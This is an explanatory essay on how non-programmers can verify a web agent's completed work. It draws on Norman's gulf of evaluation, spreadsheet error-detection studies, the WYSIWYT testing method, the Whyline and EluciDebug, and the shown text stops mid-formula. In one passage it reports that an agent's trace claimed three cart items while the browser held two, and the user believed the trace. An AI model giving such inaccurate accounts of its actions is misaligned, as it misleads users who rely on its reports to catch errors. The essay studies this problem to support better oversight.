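# Can non-expert users check what an AI agent did for them in a web interface?

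## The gulf of evaluation and what it means to check an agent

An office worker asks an AI agent to reassign a departing colleague's customer records to someone else on the team, and a few minutes later gets a message that it is done. The agent is a web agent, a language model that operates websites by reading pages and clicking, typing and scrolling. People who cannot program now give such agents ordinary work in web applications, and they have to judge for themselves whether the work is right. Research on human-computer interaction has covered a closely related problem since the 1980s, including how people work out what a machine has done and how spreadsheet users find their own mistakes. Much of that research uses a term from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, the gulf of evaluation.

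### Norman's two gulfs

Users' goals and a machine's states are described in different terms, so someone has to translate in both directions. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, gave the example of a bath: the bather cares about temperature and rate of flow, but the taps control hot and cold water separately. He described a gulf in each direction. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions a system allows. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what the system did and the user's ability to perceive it, interpret it and compare it with what they wanted. Norman credited the image of a gulf to Hutchins and Hollan, with whom he had already published it in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985). That paper treats the gulfs as a matter of mental effort, so the better an interface bridges them, the less its user has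 to think.

Norman divided the use of a machine into seven stages. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the state of the system, interprets that state and evaluates it against the goal. He called this an approximation because people skip and repeat stages. The last three stages make up the evaluation side, and the office worker has to complete all three.

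To perceive the result, the worker must get the customer records onto the screen, because the agent's message does not show the actual state of the database. The list of records may run over several pages, or a filter from last week may still hide part of it.

Interpreting takes some knowledge of the application. Suppose the "owner" column now shows the new colleague's name. In some applications, changing the owner also transfers open tasks and scheduled calls, but in others these stay with the person who left, so the name alone doesn't show whether the handover is complete.

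The worker wanted to move all of the departing colleague's customers and nobody else's. Comparing the result with that goal is difficult because the worker needs to know which customers the colleague had, and the reassignment has overwritten that information. The new colleague's list mixes the transferred customers with those who were already there.

Hutchins and his co-authors described the same difficulty with a water tank. An operator wants to control how fast the level rises, but the meter shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it for a while and work out the rate in their head. A customer list has the same problem, because it shows who owns each record now, but the worker needs to know what changed. Showing the old owner beside the new one would be like using the better meter in their example, which shows the rate directly.

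Later summaries tend to shorten the idea. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes the gulf of evaluation as arising when a user cannot interpret the system's output, and omits the step of comparing that output with the user's goal. That comparison is probably the hardest of the three steps for the office worker.

*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) added a gulf of envisioning for language models, the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt written with foresight of what the model can do with it. This gulf covers not knowing what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect of its output.

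### People who program to get other work done

Much of what researchers know about how ordinary people check a computer's work comes from studies of end-user programmers, people who are not professional programmers but write formulas, scripts or rules for their own work. Examples include an accountant who writes formulas in a budget spreadsheet and a shop manager who sets up mail rules to sort orders into folders.

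Spreadsheets are harder to check than they seem, because they show values and keep the formulas behind the grid. Norman named the spreadsheet among the good examples of a system that fits the way its users already think, and Hutchins and colleagues praised its output for continually showing the current state as values change. But the formulas contain assumptions about data sources and dependencies that nobody can see in the cells, as Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. A sum that stops one row short, for example, is a silent error because it produces no warning and still gives a plausible total.

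To debug the spreadsheet, the accountant must first suspect an error, then trace the wrong total to its cause, then repair the formula without breaking another. Suspecting an error requires an oracle, which is a way of knowing what the right result would be. End-user programmers usually rely on their own knowledge, such as a memory of roughly what travel cost last year. Professional programmers can write tests that store the expected results, and they are trained to narrow down faults. The accountant typically has neither the tests nor the training, and debugging takes time away from the budget the spreadsheet was made for.

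Like the accountant, the office worker knows the customers well and the software only slightly. But the accountant wrote the formulas and can reread them, while the office worker wrote only a sentence, which does not contain the steps the agent took.

### What a web agent does and what it leaves behind

A web agent works in a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. The software around the model captures the current page, as a screenshot or as a list of its text and buttons, and passes it to the model with the user's request and a history of the steps so far. The model reasons in text about what to do next and names an action, such as a click on "Change owner". The software performs the click in a browser and captures the page again. The loop repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of an action. If a save fails because a required field is empty, and the model misses the error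 notice on the page, the loop continues.

A run of this kind leaves several records, and they differ in who wrote them and what they can settle.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it offers the office worker |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model writes it before acting | What the agent meant to do |
| Log | The surrounding software writes it during the run | Every action in raw form, which few users can read |
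| Trace | The interface assembles it for the user from plan, steps, explanations and screenshots | As much of the work as the designers chose to show |
| Report | The model writes it at the end | What the agent states it did |
| Final state | The web application holds it | The customer records as they now stand |

Magentic-UI, a research interface for supervising a web agent, shows how detailed a trace can be. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists the trace's parts: the steps of the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots at regular intervals that the user can open from the corresponding action. The interface also shows a live view of the browser while the agent runs and a "Final Answer" at the end.

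Only the final state shows the agent's results directly. Hutchins et al. distinguished two kinds of interface. In the first, which works like a conversation, the system describes the results of actions in a world the user cannot see. In the second, which works like a model of the world, the user acts on the objects and watches them change. A web application is largely the second kind. Adding an agent brings back the conversation, so the user now has the agent's description of the customer records and, in another tab, the records themselves.

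An agent's trace can differ from the actual state of the web page. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, tried Magentic-UI on a few tasks, including putting a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The trace recorded three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. This was one person and one order, but the participant worked in technology and could have found the correct information in the browser.

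Researchers who grade agents do not rely on the agent's account. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents deal with simulated businesses, and graders examine the final state of every business and mailbox as well as what the agent said. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) uses an agent as the evaluator. It reads the saved records of a run and can then inspect the original workspace. After an export task, for example, it checks that the PDF exists and opens it to compare the contents with the source. An office worker could do the same, but would have to remember the task's requirements, which the evaluator gets as a written list.

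### Checking work one did not do

Post-hoc verification means checking an agent's work after it has finished. The question is whether people who do not program can tell a right result from a wrong one, using the application and whatever trace and report the interface provides, with less effort than the task itself would have taken. The most important failure is false acceptance, judging a wrong result to be correct, because it can leave an error in place, such as the wrong owner on a customer record. Rejecting good work wastes time but does not introduce such an error. Effort also matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite earlier work in which cumbersome communication led people to check less, or to spend longer checking than they would have needed for the task.

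In Norman's scheme, one person goes through all seven stages. The bather knows which tap they turned and judges the water temperature with that in mind. With a web agent, the user sets the goal and forms some intention, the agent specifies and executes the actions, and the user carries out the last three stages. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a general change in computing, in which users state the outcome they want and leave the operations to the system. It divides Norman's two gulfs into three: specification (telling the AI what to do), process (how the AI does it) and validation (verifying and understanding the output). The process gulf is partly about evaluation because knowing how a result came about can help users judge it, which is the main argument for showing them a trace.

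They also suggest that the validation gulf may become impossible to bridge completely as AI systems surpass their users' expertise. That worry applies more to a long mathematical proof than to customer records. Any office worker can tell whether a single record has the right owner, but checking every record is hard, including those nobody would think to open.

The user also may not have watched the agent work. Eight of the twelve technology employees wanted to do something else while Magentic-UI ran. Norman had already observed that delay makes evaluation harder. His refrigerator needed 24 hours to settle after a change to its controls, and by then its owner no longer remembered the change. He expected users of slow systems to forget the details of both their intentions and their actions.

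Doing the work by hand also teaches the worker what to check. Someone who reassigns the customers one at a time sees every name, and would stop at the one who was promised a particular salesperson. Subramonyam and colleagues make this point about writing. A person who only states a goal and then reads the output has skipped the planning that would have supplied standards for judging it, and may rely too much on the model as a result. They argue from cognitive theory, with a retirement toast as their main example, and did not test the claim on people checking an agent's changes. They distinguish this gap from Norman's gulf of evaluation, which comes from poor feedback and which better displays can narrow. If the office worker never decided whether dormant customers should move too, the agent had to decide, and researchers on agents call this kind of choice an assumption. A perfect display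 of every moved record would reveal the assumption, but the worker would still have to judge whether it was right.

In 1986 Norman warned of "overautomation", which turns the user into a passive observer with no control over which operations take place or how. His view had shifted by *The "Problem" of Automation*, in which Norman (1989) blamed inadequate feedback to the people in charge rather than the amount of automation. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), he asked that people be able to find out what an agent did for them, trace the sequence of its actions and undo any they thought unwarranted. He expected people to tire of complete accounts once they trusted the agent but to always want the option, just as many people review their bank records each month and seldom find an error. The comparison is good but flatters agents, because a bank statement lists every payment,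 while an agent that reports only "done" gives users no such list to check.

Sabouri and colleagues doubt that reviewing finished work can be enough. They write that the user must "assess an artifact they did not witness being built". They interviewed eight people who had tried an early version of their spreadsheet agent, six of them from computer science or electrical engineering, and sorted their complaints by gulf. One participant could not find out why the agent had chosen one option among several, which is a failure of evaluation. Five hesitated to correct a step because they could not foresee what else would change, so users who found an error still faced a gulf of execution when they wanted to fix it.

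### Checking an answer and checking a change

If the office worker had asked how many customers the departing colleague had, the agent would have returned an answer and left the records alone. The worker could have checked the answer by looking up the number or by running the search again to see whether the result matched. Reassigning the customers changes the records, so it takes more checking. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), a benchmark that simulates the surroundings in which an agent acts, makes this distinction in its rules. An operation that only reads must leave an empty list of changes, and one that modifies something must produce the specified changes every time it succeeds.

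Let B be the state of the application before the run, A the state afterwards, and W the set of changes the user wanted. An answer is right if it agrees with B, and the run should leave A equal to B. A change is right if the difference between B and A is exactly W. The user normally sees only A. If part of W is missing, the user can find out by opening the records they asked about, provided they know which those were. If the agent changed something outside W, the change could be anywhere in the application, and a user who opens only the expected records will not find it.

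The value of a late check depends on whether the user can still reverse the change. *DelegationBench* (2026), which measures when agents ask before acting, gives the example of an agent told to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The user has 30 days to restore a file if the agent moves it to the Trash, but cannot restore it if the agent deletes it permanently. The office worker can set the owners back if somebody still knows who they were, but cannot recall any emails the application automatically sent to customers about their new contact. Scores for completed tasks can miss these consequences. According to *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), a run that counts as complete may still have left effects that the user had to undo.

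Users also cannot count on the agent to ask them before it acts. In the *DelegationBench* tests, every model stopped to ask less often when it carried out a task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action.

Experiments with people have mostly tested whether they can check an agent's answers, rather than its actions. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin's team, only one of the three tasks, ordering a pizza, changed anything on a website. When the team later tested a new interface, they used tasks in which the agent answered questions.

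## Spreadsheet users looking for errors in their own formulas

In most experiments on finding spreadsheet errors, researchers plant a known number of errors in a spreadsheet, ask volunteers to inspect it, and count how many they find. The volunteers know there are errors to find, which gives them an advantage over an office worker who has only an agent's message that a task is done. But they did not build the spreadsheet, and in that respect they are more like someone checking an agent's work than someone checking their own formulas.

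### How many errors people find

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance*, Galletta, Abraham and colleagues (1993) gave 30 certified public accountants and 30 MBA students six small spreadsheets with up to two errors each. On average they found about 55% of the errors, although the errors were simple and conspicuous. The accountants were better than the MBA students at finding accounting errors. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors. People who knew both accounting and spreadsheets found the most errors in the least time.

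Having other people check a spreadsheet helps to a limited extent. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, had 60 undergraduates in management information systems inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, and tried to keep them from rushing. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then inspected the sheet again in groups of three and caught 83%. The whole gain came from pooling what members had found individually, since no group found an error that all three had missed. One group left out an error that a member had already found.

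Planted errors might be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used spreadsheets with 97 accidental errors. Inspectors found 54 of them, or 56%, which is close to the rates for planted errors. The experiment also tested two programs that scan spreadsheets for faults. Five people each ran both programs on the 97 errors, and the programs flagged an error in five of the 970 opportunities.

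The programs did so badly partly because many errors were in the plan. If a developer forgets to include insurance in a budget, the formulas for everything else can still be correct, so a program that scans formulas has nothing to flag. When the plan was right but the developer made a mistake carrying it out, people found 69% of the errors and the programs still found under 2%. An agent's wrong assumption about dormant customers would be like an error in the plan, because each record the agent moved could still be free of errors.

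### Why a grid of values hides the computation

Besides hiding its formulas, a spreadsheet shows each result only for the inputs currently in the sheet. The user cannot see what a formula would produce with different inputs, and a formula with an "if" may have a branch that has never run.

Totals at the bottom of a sheet also depend on long chains of other cells, so a small error rate per cell adds up. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) reports that laboratory studies found uncorrected errors in at least 1% of formula cells. If a total depends on 100 formulas and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real spreadsheets do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the paper also cites four field audits that found errors in 91% of 54 spreadsheets.

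In 1996, Galletta, Hartzel and three co-authors tested whether seeing the formulas helps people find errors in a spreadsheet. They asked 113 MBA students to look for eight planted errors in a one-page spreadsheet. Four groups had an ordinary spreadsheet, on paper or on screen, with or without access to the formulas. A fifth group had a printout with each formula in small type directly under its value. Overall, the students found about half of the errors. Those who could consult the formulas did no better than those who saw only the final numbers. The printout with formulas under the values did not help either, though it seemed to reduce the number of correct items that students wrongly reported as errors. Students who worked on paper found more errors than those who worked on screen, but took longer.

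This result is discouraging for the idea that transparency alone will narrow the gulf of evaluation. In Norman's terms, a visible formula helps users perceive the computation, but they still have to interpret it and compare it with what they wanted. Someone who sees that a total adds up rows 2 to 11 still has to notice that the last travel expense is in row 12. The test used only a single page, and access to formulas may matter more in a large workbook. Still, the result is a reason for caution about agent interfaces, including those for editing spreadsheets, that help users mainly by showing more of the steps.

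### How sure people are of their own work

People badly underestimate the chance that a spreadsheet they built themselves is wrong. Panko asked 80 undergraduates in management information systems to build a two-year income statement for a company that sells slow cookers, from a written description of its costs and sales. Thirty-five worked alone and the rest in groups of three. Afterwards, the students estimated the probability that they had made an error.

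People who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that their spreadsheet contained an error, but 86% of them had made one. Groups estimated 13%, and 27% of them had made an error. Their estimate was closer mainly because they made fewer mistakes. After the experiment, Panko showed one class the results and asked those who had worked alone to raise a hand if they thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, and well over half raised a hand.

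Experienced spreadsheet developers, like students, overrate themselves. Panko cites a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould in which nine highly experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. Errors turned up in 63% of the 27 spreadsheets, and every developer made at least one. On average, the developers rated their confidence in their work at four on a five-point scale, or "quite confident". Panko concedes that this may indicate only moderate confidence, which was one reason for asking the students for a probability instead.

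Panko argues that spreadsheet users misjudge their own accuracy because they get too little feedback. Experts judge their accuracy well when they get regular, detailed feedback on how often they are wrong. Bridge players learn and analyze the outcome of each hand, and their confidence matches their results. Blackjack dealers see just as many cards but don't need to think about each outcome, and they are no better than lay people at judging their own accuracy. Spreadsheet users rarely test their finished work, so they seldom learn about the errors that remain. Skipping the test also has an immediate reward, because they finish sooner.

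The same could easily happen with agents. A user who accepts a wrong result and never learns of the error will remember the run as a success. In a second experiment, Panko tried a simple substitute for feedback by telling people before they started what percentage of earlier participants had got the task wrong. The warning reduced overconfidence and errors only modestly.

### What You See Is What You Test

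Gregg Rothermel, Margaret Burnett and their colleagues wanted to give spreadsheet users some of the benefits of software testing without teaching them to be testers. Their method, "What You See Is What You Test" (WYSIWYT), is part of Forms/3, a research spreadsheet language. *Integrating Automated Test Generation into the WYSIWYT Spreadsheet Testing Methodology* (Fisher, Rothermel and colleagues, 2006) explains how it works.

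Every cell with a formula starts with a red border, which means nobody has tested it. Cells that hold plain inputs have a thin black border because they contain no references to test. When the user decides that a cell's value is right for the current inputs, they click a small box in the corner of the cell, and a check mark appears. The system then marks the references between cells that helped produce that value as validated. As more of a cell's references are validated, its border changes from red through purple to blue. The border color shows what the researchers call the cell's "testedness".

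The system tracks definition-use associations. Each one links an expression that can give a cell its value (the definition) to a place where a formula refers to that cell (the use). Inputs exercise an association when they cause both the definition and the use to run. The user validates an exercised association by ticking either the cell that contains the use or a later cell whose value depends on it. Testing is adequate by this criterion once the user has validated every association. The researchers chose to track references because a large share of spreadsheet faults are wrong references in formulas.

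Take a small shop's spreadsheet with three cells:

- **Order** is an input, the value of the goods.
- **Shipping** is 0 if Order is more than 50, and otherwise 5.
- **Total** is Order plus Shipping.

This sheet has five associations. Two exist because Shipping refers to Order in its condition, which can be true or false. The third exists because Total refers to Order. The last two exist because Total also refers to Shipping, whose value can come from either the 0 or the 5.

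| What the user does | Order | Shipping | Total | Associations validated | Borders of Shipping and Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters an order of 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 of 5 | Red |
| Ticks Total | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3 of 5 | Purple |
| Changes the order to 30 | 30 | 5 | 35 | 3 of 5 | Purple |
| Ticks Total again | 30 | 5 | 35 | 5 of 5 | Blue |

Shipping's border turned blue even though the user never ticked it, because Total used its value and the system also credits the cells that supplied a result. After the first tick, both borders had stayed purple because the branch that charges 5 had not run. Even a user who knows nothing about branches can see from the purple that something remains to be tested. After the order changes to 30, a question mark in the box on Total means that another tick would increase testedness.

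If the user later edits the Shipping formula, the system finds the associations that the edit might affect and marks them for retesting, and the borders become less blue. This is perhaps the most useful part of the method, because few people who check by eye keep track of which earlier checks a change has made obsolete.

Users sometimes cannot think of inputs that would reach the remaining branches. A "Help Me Test" button searches for such inputs, and in performance tests it found them within four seconds about 90% of the time. *End-User Software Engineering*, Burnett's summary of the Oregon State University group's experiments, reports a think-aloud study in which twelve participants had to modify a spreadsheet. The six who had the button did much better than the six who did not. They tried their own values first and used the button when they could think of no more.

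Karen Rothermel led the first experiment on the method as a whole in autumn 1999. People who used it tested significantly more effectively and efficiently than people who did not, even without training in the theory behind it, and they were significantly less overconfident. The drop in overconfidence may explain part of the improvement, since users could see from a red border that a plausible number had not been checked. Vijay Krishna led a second experiment in autumn 2000, in which end users maintained an existing spreadsheet. Fisher and colleagues conclude from the two experiments that the method can help end users test more adequately and efficiently and detect faults.

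### Drawing users into testing

None of this helps people who ignore the boxes. Someone who opens a spreadsheet to forecast a budget wants the forecast, and learning an unfamiliar testing feature takes time now for a benefit that may never come. *Harnessing Curiosity to Increase Correctness in End-User Programming* (Wilson, Burnett and colleagues, 2003) proposed a strategy for this problem called "surprise, explain, reward". The paper applied it to assertions, which even professional programmers tend to avoid writing. An assertion states what values a cell may hold, such as "0 to 8" for the hours an employee can be credited with on a Monday.

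The system surprises users with deliberately bad guesses. When the user presses "Help Me Test", it proposes an assertion for each input cell based only on the values it has just tried, so the cell for Monday's hours might show "-1 to 0", even though nobody can work negative hours. Users would probably overlook a sensible guess, but according to the curiosity research behind the strategy, people who notice a gap in what they know will look for an explanation.

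When the user rests the mouse on the assertion, a short note explains what it means, suggests fixing it, and mentions the benefit, protection against bad values. The designers worded the note so that the computer "wonders" whether its guess is right, because earlier research had found that some users think computers are always correct.

The reward can come immediately. If the user changes the range to "0 to 8" while the cell still holds −1, a red circle appears around the −1. The system also uses the assertions on input cells to work out ranges for formula results. In Wilson and colleagues' payroll example, the formula for weekday hours counts Tuesday twice, so a limit of eight hours a day allows a total of 48 hours instead of 40. A user who has put "0 to 40" on the weekly total sees a conflict between the two ranges, which leads them to the faulty formula.

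The system opens no dialog boxes and does not force anyone to respond. In the study of the strategy, some users ignored the odd assertions for the first several minutes. The strategy did get end users to enter assertions, though, and these helped them find errors. An earlier experiment had shown that people fix significantly more bugs when computer scientists enter correct assertions for them, but not whether users would write their own. A controlled experiment in summer 2003 compared ways of bringing surprises to users' attention. Oregon State University reports several reasons to let users decide when to deal with an interruption, and no reasons to interrupt them immediately.

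These features answer questions that their designers expected users to have. *Supporting End-User Debugging* (Kissinger, Burnett and colleagues, 2006) studied what users themselves wanted to know while debugging a spreadsheet with such tools. Users had questions about the features, but they also wanted to know what to do next and whether a value or formula was right. A think-aloud study from winter 2003 fits with users wanting to know what to do next. Its participants used a tool that pointed out cells likely to contain a fault only when they had run out of ideas, and one of the main ways it helped was by leading them to a suitable strategy.

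### The oracle problem

What You See Is What You Test can compute which references a check mark covers, but it relies on the user to know whether the value is right. This second need is harder to meet, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem.

Suppose the shop's carrier has raised its price from 5 to 6 and nobody has updated the formula. A user who remembers the old price sees a total of 35 for an order of 30 and ticks it. The borders turn blue as they would for a correct value. A tick also counts as a test of the cells that feed the ticked one, so one mistaken tick can make a chain of formulas look better tested.

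A spreadsheet can also contain an error even if the user was right to tick every result they ticked. Suppose the shop promises free shipping on orders of 50 or more, but the formula requires more than 50. The totals for orders of 60 and 30 are both correct, so the user ticks both, and this validates all five associations. But a customer whose order is exactly 50 is charged 5 for shipping that should be free. The criterion requires only one correct result per association, so a user can meet it without testing the values at the edge of a rule.

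The method is worse at catching omissions, because it tracks only references that exist. If the shop should add a packaging fee but no formula includes one, no cell's border will stay red to flag it. The user has to notice the missing fee, which takes the same knowledge of the business that helped the accountants in the 1993 experiment. A fully blue sheet might even discourage users from looking, much as green check marks in an agent's trace can raise a reader's confidence.

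The Oregon State researchers looked for ways to help users judge whether spreadsheet values were right. In a winter 2001 experiment, end users did this better with a "temporal window", part of the group's work on spreadsheets whose values change over time, than without one. Assertions also help, because they let users write down part of what they know, such as that an employee's hours on Monday must be between 0 and 8. But that range will catch a value of −1 and miss a value of 7 when the employee worked 6 hours.

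"Help Me Test" finds test inputs quickly, but they can look odd to someone who knows what the spreadsheet is for, and the user still has to decide whether the result is right. An agent interface could similarly take the office worker through every reassigned customer and record a tick for each, but it would not show customers the agent hadn't moved.

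## Programs that answer "why": the Whyline and EluciDebug

What You See Is What You Test shows spreadsheet users which formulas nobody has tested, but someone who finds a wrong value still has to work out what caused it. Two later research tools help people find out why a program did what it did. The Whyline (2004) answers questions about programs that people write themselves, and EluciDebug (2015) explains the choices of an email sorter that learns from examples.

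### Six barriers and the two gulfs

Ko, Myers and Aung (2004), in *Six Learning Barriers in End-User Programming Systems*, studied beginners learning Visual Basic.NET and sorted what stopped them into six types of barrier. According to Ko's *Barriers to Successful End-User Programming*, more than thirty students built simple forms and user interfaces. They could take any problem they felt unable to overcome to a teaching assistant, who wrote down the problem and what the student had already tried.

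The table gives the six barriers, with Ko's own examples for the first four. The last column applies Norman's definitions to them.

| Barrier | What the student is stuck on | Example | Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | How to solve the problem at all | Sorting a list | Execution |
| Selection | Which piece of code does what they want | Something that tracks time | Execution |
| Use | How to use that code properly | Starting and stopping a timer | Execution |
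| Coordination | How to make pieces of code work together | Sending data from one form to another | Execution |
| Understanding | What might have caused the program's behavior | A button does nothing, for no apparent reason | Evaluation |
| Information | How to find the facts that would test a guess | Whether the button's code ever ran | Evaluation |

The barriers fit Norman's model only loosely in places. A student who has no idea how to sort a list lacks a plan, whatever the programming system allows. An information barrier also involves execution, because the student may know what to look up but not how to make the debugger show it. But information and understanding barriers do resemble the first two steps of Norman's evaluation. In his course slides *Programming Languages Are User Interfaces*, Ko describes an information barrier as difficulty observing a program's internal behavior, and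 an understanding barrier as difficulty interpreting unexpected behavior.

None of the six involves failing to notice a wrong result. The students brought the assistants problems they already knew about, so the method could not have detected errors nobody suspected.

A web agent handles most of the execution barriers for the office worker. The understanding and information barriers remain, which are the two Ko credits the Whyline with lowering.

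### Why Pac-Man did not shrink

In *Designing the Whyline*, Ko and Myers describe a tool they built for Alice, a programming environment in which people create animated 3D worlds by dragging tiles of code into place. They had earlier watched novices and experts debug in Alice. When something went wrong, 68% of the programmers' questions were about why something didn't happen, and the rest were about why something did. Half of all errors came from false beliefs that programmers formed while debugging an earlier error. Someone who guesses the wrong cause may "repair" code that was working and so add a second error.

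Experienced developers also guess badly. In *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output*, Ko and Myers report that in their investigations, developers' first guesses about the cause of a problem were wrong almost 90% of the time. Ordinary debugging tools depend on such guesses, because the user has to choose a line of code or a variable to inspect.

A Whyline user starts from what is on the screen. One participant, whom the researchers call Ellen, was making a game in which Pac-Man should shrink when a chasing ghost touches him. When she played it, the ghost touched Pac-Man but he stayed the same size.

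Ellen pressed a "why" button, which opened a menu with "why did" and "why didn't". Each option listed the objects in her game that had changed or could have changed, and each object had a list of possible changes. She chose "Why didn't Pac resize .5?" When the mouse rested on a question, the Whyline highlighted the code that would make that change. Sometimes the menu alone was enough to reveal a mistake. Another participant, who had confused two dots in her game, noticed that the menu had no questions about the other dots and understood her mistake within nine seconds.

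The Whyline answered Ellen with a small diagram of the events that had kept Pac-Man from shrinking. The instruction to shrink depended on a condition that was false because the big dot's "isEaten" property was true. Arrows connected each event to the ones it had affected. The events were arranged in time order from left to right, and when Ellen dragged a cursor back along this timeline, the game returned to its state at that moment. She saw that Pac-Man had eaten the big dot, which in her game stops the ghost from chasing, so the program was doing what she had written. Without the answer, she might have searched for an error that did not exist.

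### How the Whyline finds an answer

The Whyline records every time the running program sets or uses a property's value. It combines this record with the code to compute a slice, the part of the execution that affected the event in question.

To answer a "why did" question, the Whyline starts from the last time the instruction ran. It works backwards to the conditions that allowed the instruction to run, and to the events that set the values in those conditions. Its diagram shows at most two conditions so that it stays readable. The user can double-click an event to see what caused it.

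A "why didn't" question has no event to start from, so the Whyline starts from the code. It finds the instruction that would have made the change, then the condition that blocked it, and then the reasons the condition came out as it did each time the program tested it. This can lead to three kinds of answer:

- A condition went the wrong way, as in Ellen's game.
- The change could never have happened, for example because nothing in the program calls the instruction.
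- The change did happen, but had no visible effect.

People who used the Whyline asked 19 "why didn't" questions during the study. Seven of those questions were about something that had actually happened.

### What the user studies found

The participants were master's students in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University. Their programming experience ranged from beginners' Visual Basic to extensive C++ and Java. Each had 90 minutes to build a Pac-Man game that met six specifications. Four worked without the Whyline in the first study, and five used it in the second.

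Participants with the Whyline completed an average of 3.2 of the six tasks, about 40% more than the 2.25 completed by those without it. The researchers also found six situations in which the same mistake had caused the same failure in both studies. Diagnosing these failures took a total of 120 seconds with the Whyline and 934 seconds without it, or 7.8 times as long. In the longest case, the code resized Pac-Man to 0, which Alice ignores. A participant without the tool moved code around for five and a half minutes before suspecting the resize instruction, while a participant with it asked why Pac-Man hadn't resized and found the cause in 38 seconds.

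These are large effects from very little data. The two groups took part in separate studies, and each of the six comparisons is between two people. The researchers also improved the tool between sessions. The first participant's version had no "why didn't" questions, and he called it useless. It helped with none of his three questions, while the last participant found the tool useful for all five of theirs. Timing started when a visible failure occurred, so the factor of 7.8 does not measure how long people take to notice a silent error.

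A later version for Java had a better test. Ko and Myers, in *Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline*, gave 20 master's students in software engineering two real bug reports from a program of 150,000 lines. Half used the Whyline and half used an ordinary debugger inside the same interface. All ten Whyline users solved the first task, compared with three of the others, and they were twice as fast. Four Whyline users solved the second task, and none of the others did. The participants had a median of 18 months' industry experience, so they were far from end users, but they were examining someone else's work.

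The second task illustrates how people deal with something missing. A drop-down list should have shown two classes named "MyClass" but showed only one. Whyline users mostly asked why the visible entry was there, and followed the answers back towards the code that had built the list. They hardly ever asked "why didn't" questions, even though most questions in Alice had been of this kind. Some "why didn't" answers took up to a minute to compute, which frustrated people, but the researchers could not say whether the delay was why users asked so few of these questions.

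The Whyline often led participants to the faulty part of the program without helping them see what was wrong with it. Ko and Myers attribute this to the fact that the tool had no information about what the program was supposed to do, so the user still has to know what the correct behavior would be.

Ko and Myers also worked on Crystal, a version for ordinary applications. Users can ask only about commands and events in the application's undo history. In laboratory studies, Crystal's users completed 30% more tasks, 20% faster. Crystal is probably the closest of these programs to a tool for office workers, because users ask about their own document and the answers refer to settings or inputs they can change, without requiring them to read code.

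### Debugging a program that nobody wrote

An email program that learns to sort messages follows rules that no person wrote. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues argued that these rules are still a kind of program, which determines how the computer handles future messages, and that the user may need to debug it. Nobody else is likely to, because the program exists only in that user's copy of the software.

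Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011), in *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, adapted the Whyline to a program that learns to sort messages into folders. The Whyline's answers point to source code, but a learned sorter has none, so their tool showed the weight of each word instead. When a user asked why a message would not go into the "Systems" folder, the tool showed two bars for every word, one for "Systems" and one for the folder the sorter had predicted. Dragging a bar changed the weight, and the sorter immediately reclassified every message in the inbox.

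Twenty-two students without a computer science background tried this prototype in pairs so that researchers could see where they got stuck. The researchers reused Ko's barriers with new definitions. A coordination barrier, for example, now meant trouble working out how several changes had combined to produce the current predictions. One participant said "I don't know why" about a message that had switched folders. Changing one word's weight can move many messages, so a correction that fixes the message on the screen can put others in the wrong folder.

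EluciDebug is a later prototype from this line of work. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out two main requirements for its explanations. They should be sound, meaning that what they include is true of the system, and complete, meaning that they leave out nothing important about how it works. For example, an explanation is less sound if it describes a neural network as a simple decision tree, and less complete if it shows only the ten most important of 10,000 factors.

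Full explanations can overwhelm people, so the researchers simplified the sorter itself. They used a method called naive Bayes and let it start with only ten words. In their tests, the sorter did no better with 50 words.

### How EluciDebug sorts, explains and accepts corrections

EluciDebug looks like an email program with two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it calculates a score for each folder:

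score(folder) = Pr(folder) × Pr(word 1 | folder) × Pr(word 2 | folder) × …

Pr(folder) is the share of all sorted messages that are in the folder. Pr(word | folder) is how often the word appears among the words in that folder. A word that occurs twice in the message counts twice. The program picks the folder with the higher score.

Suppose the two folders hold the same number of messages, and a new message contains "stanley" and "player". If "stanley" makes up 6% of the counted words in hockey and 1% in baseball, and "player" makes up 3% in both, the hockey score is six times the baseball score, so the sorter gives hockey a probability of 86%. If the baseball folder held three times as many messages as the hockey folder, the hockey score would be only twice the baseball score, and the probability would fall to 67%.

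The explanation shows both parts of this calculation. In a word cloud, "stanley" is large and in hockey's color because it is strong evidence for hockey. A bar chart below the cloud shows the size of each folder, and the last line gives the resulting certainty. A separate panel shows every word the sorter uses, with a bar for each folder.

Users correct the sorter in the same panel. They can add words, remove them, or drag a bar up or down. The word probabilities come from this formula:

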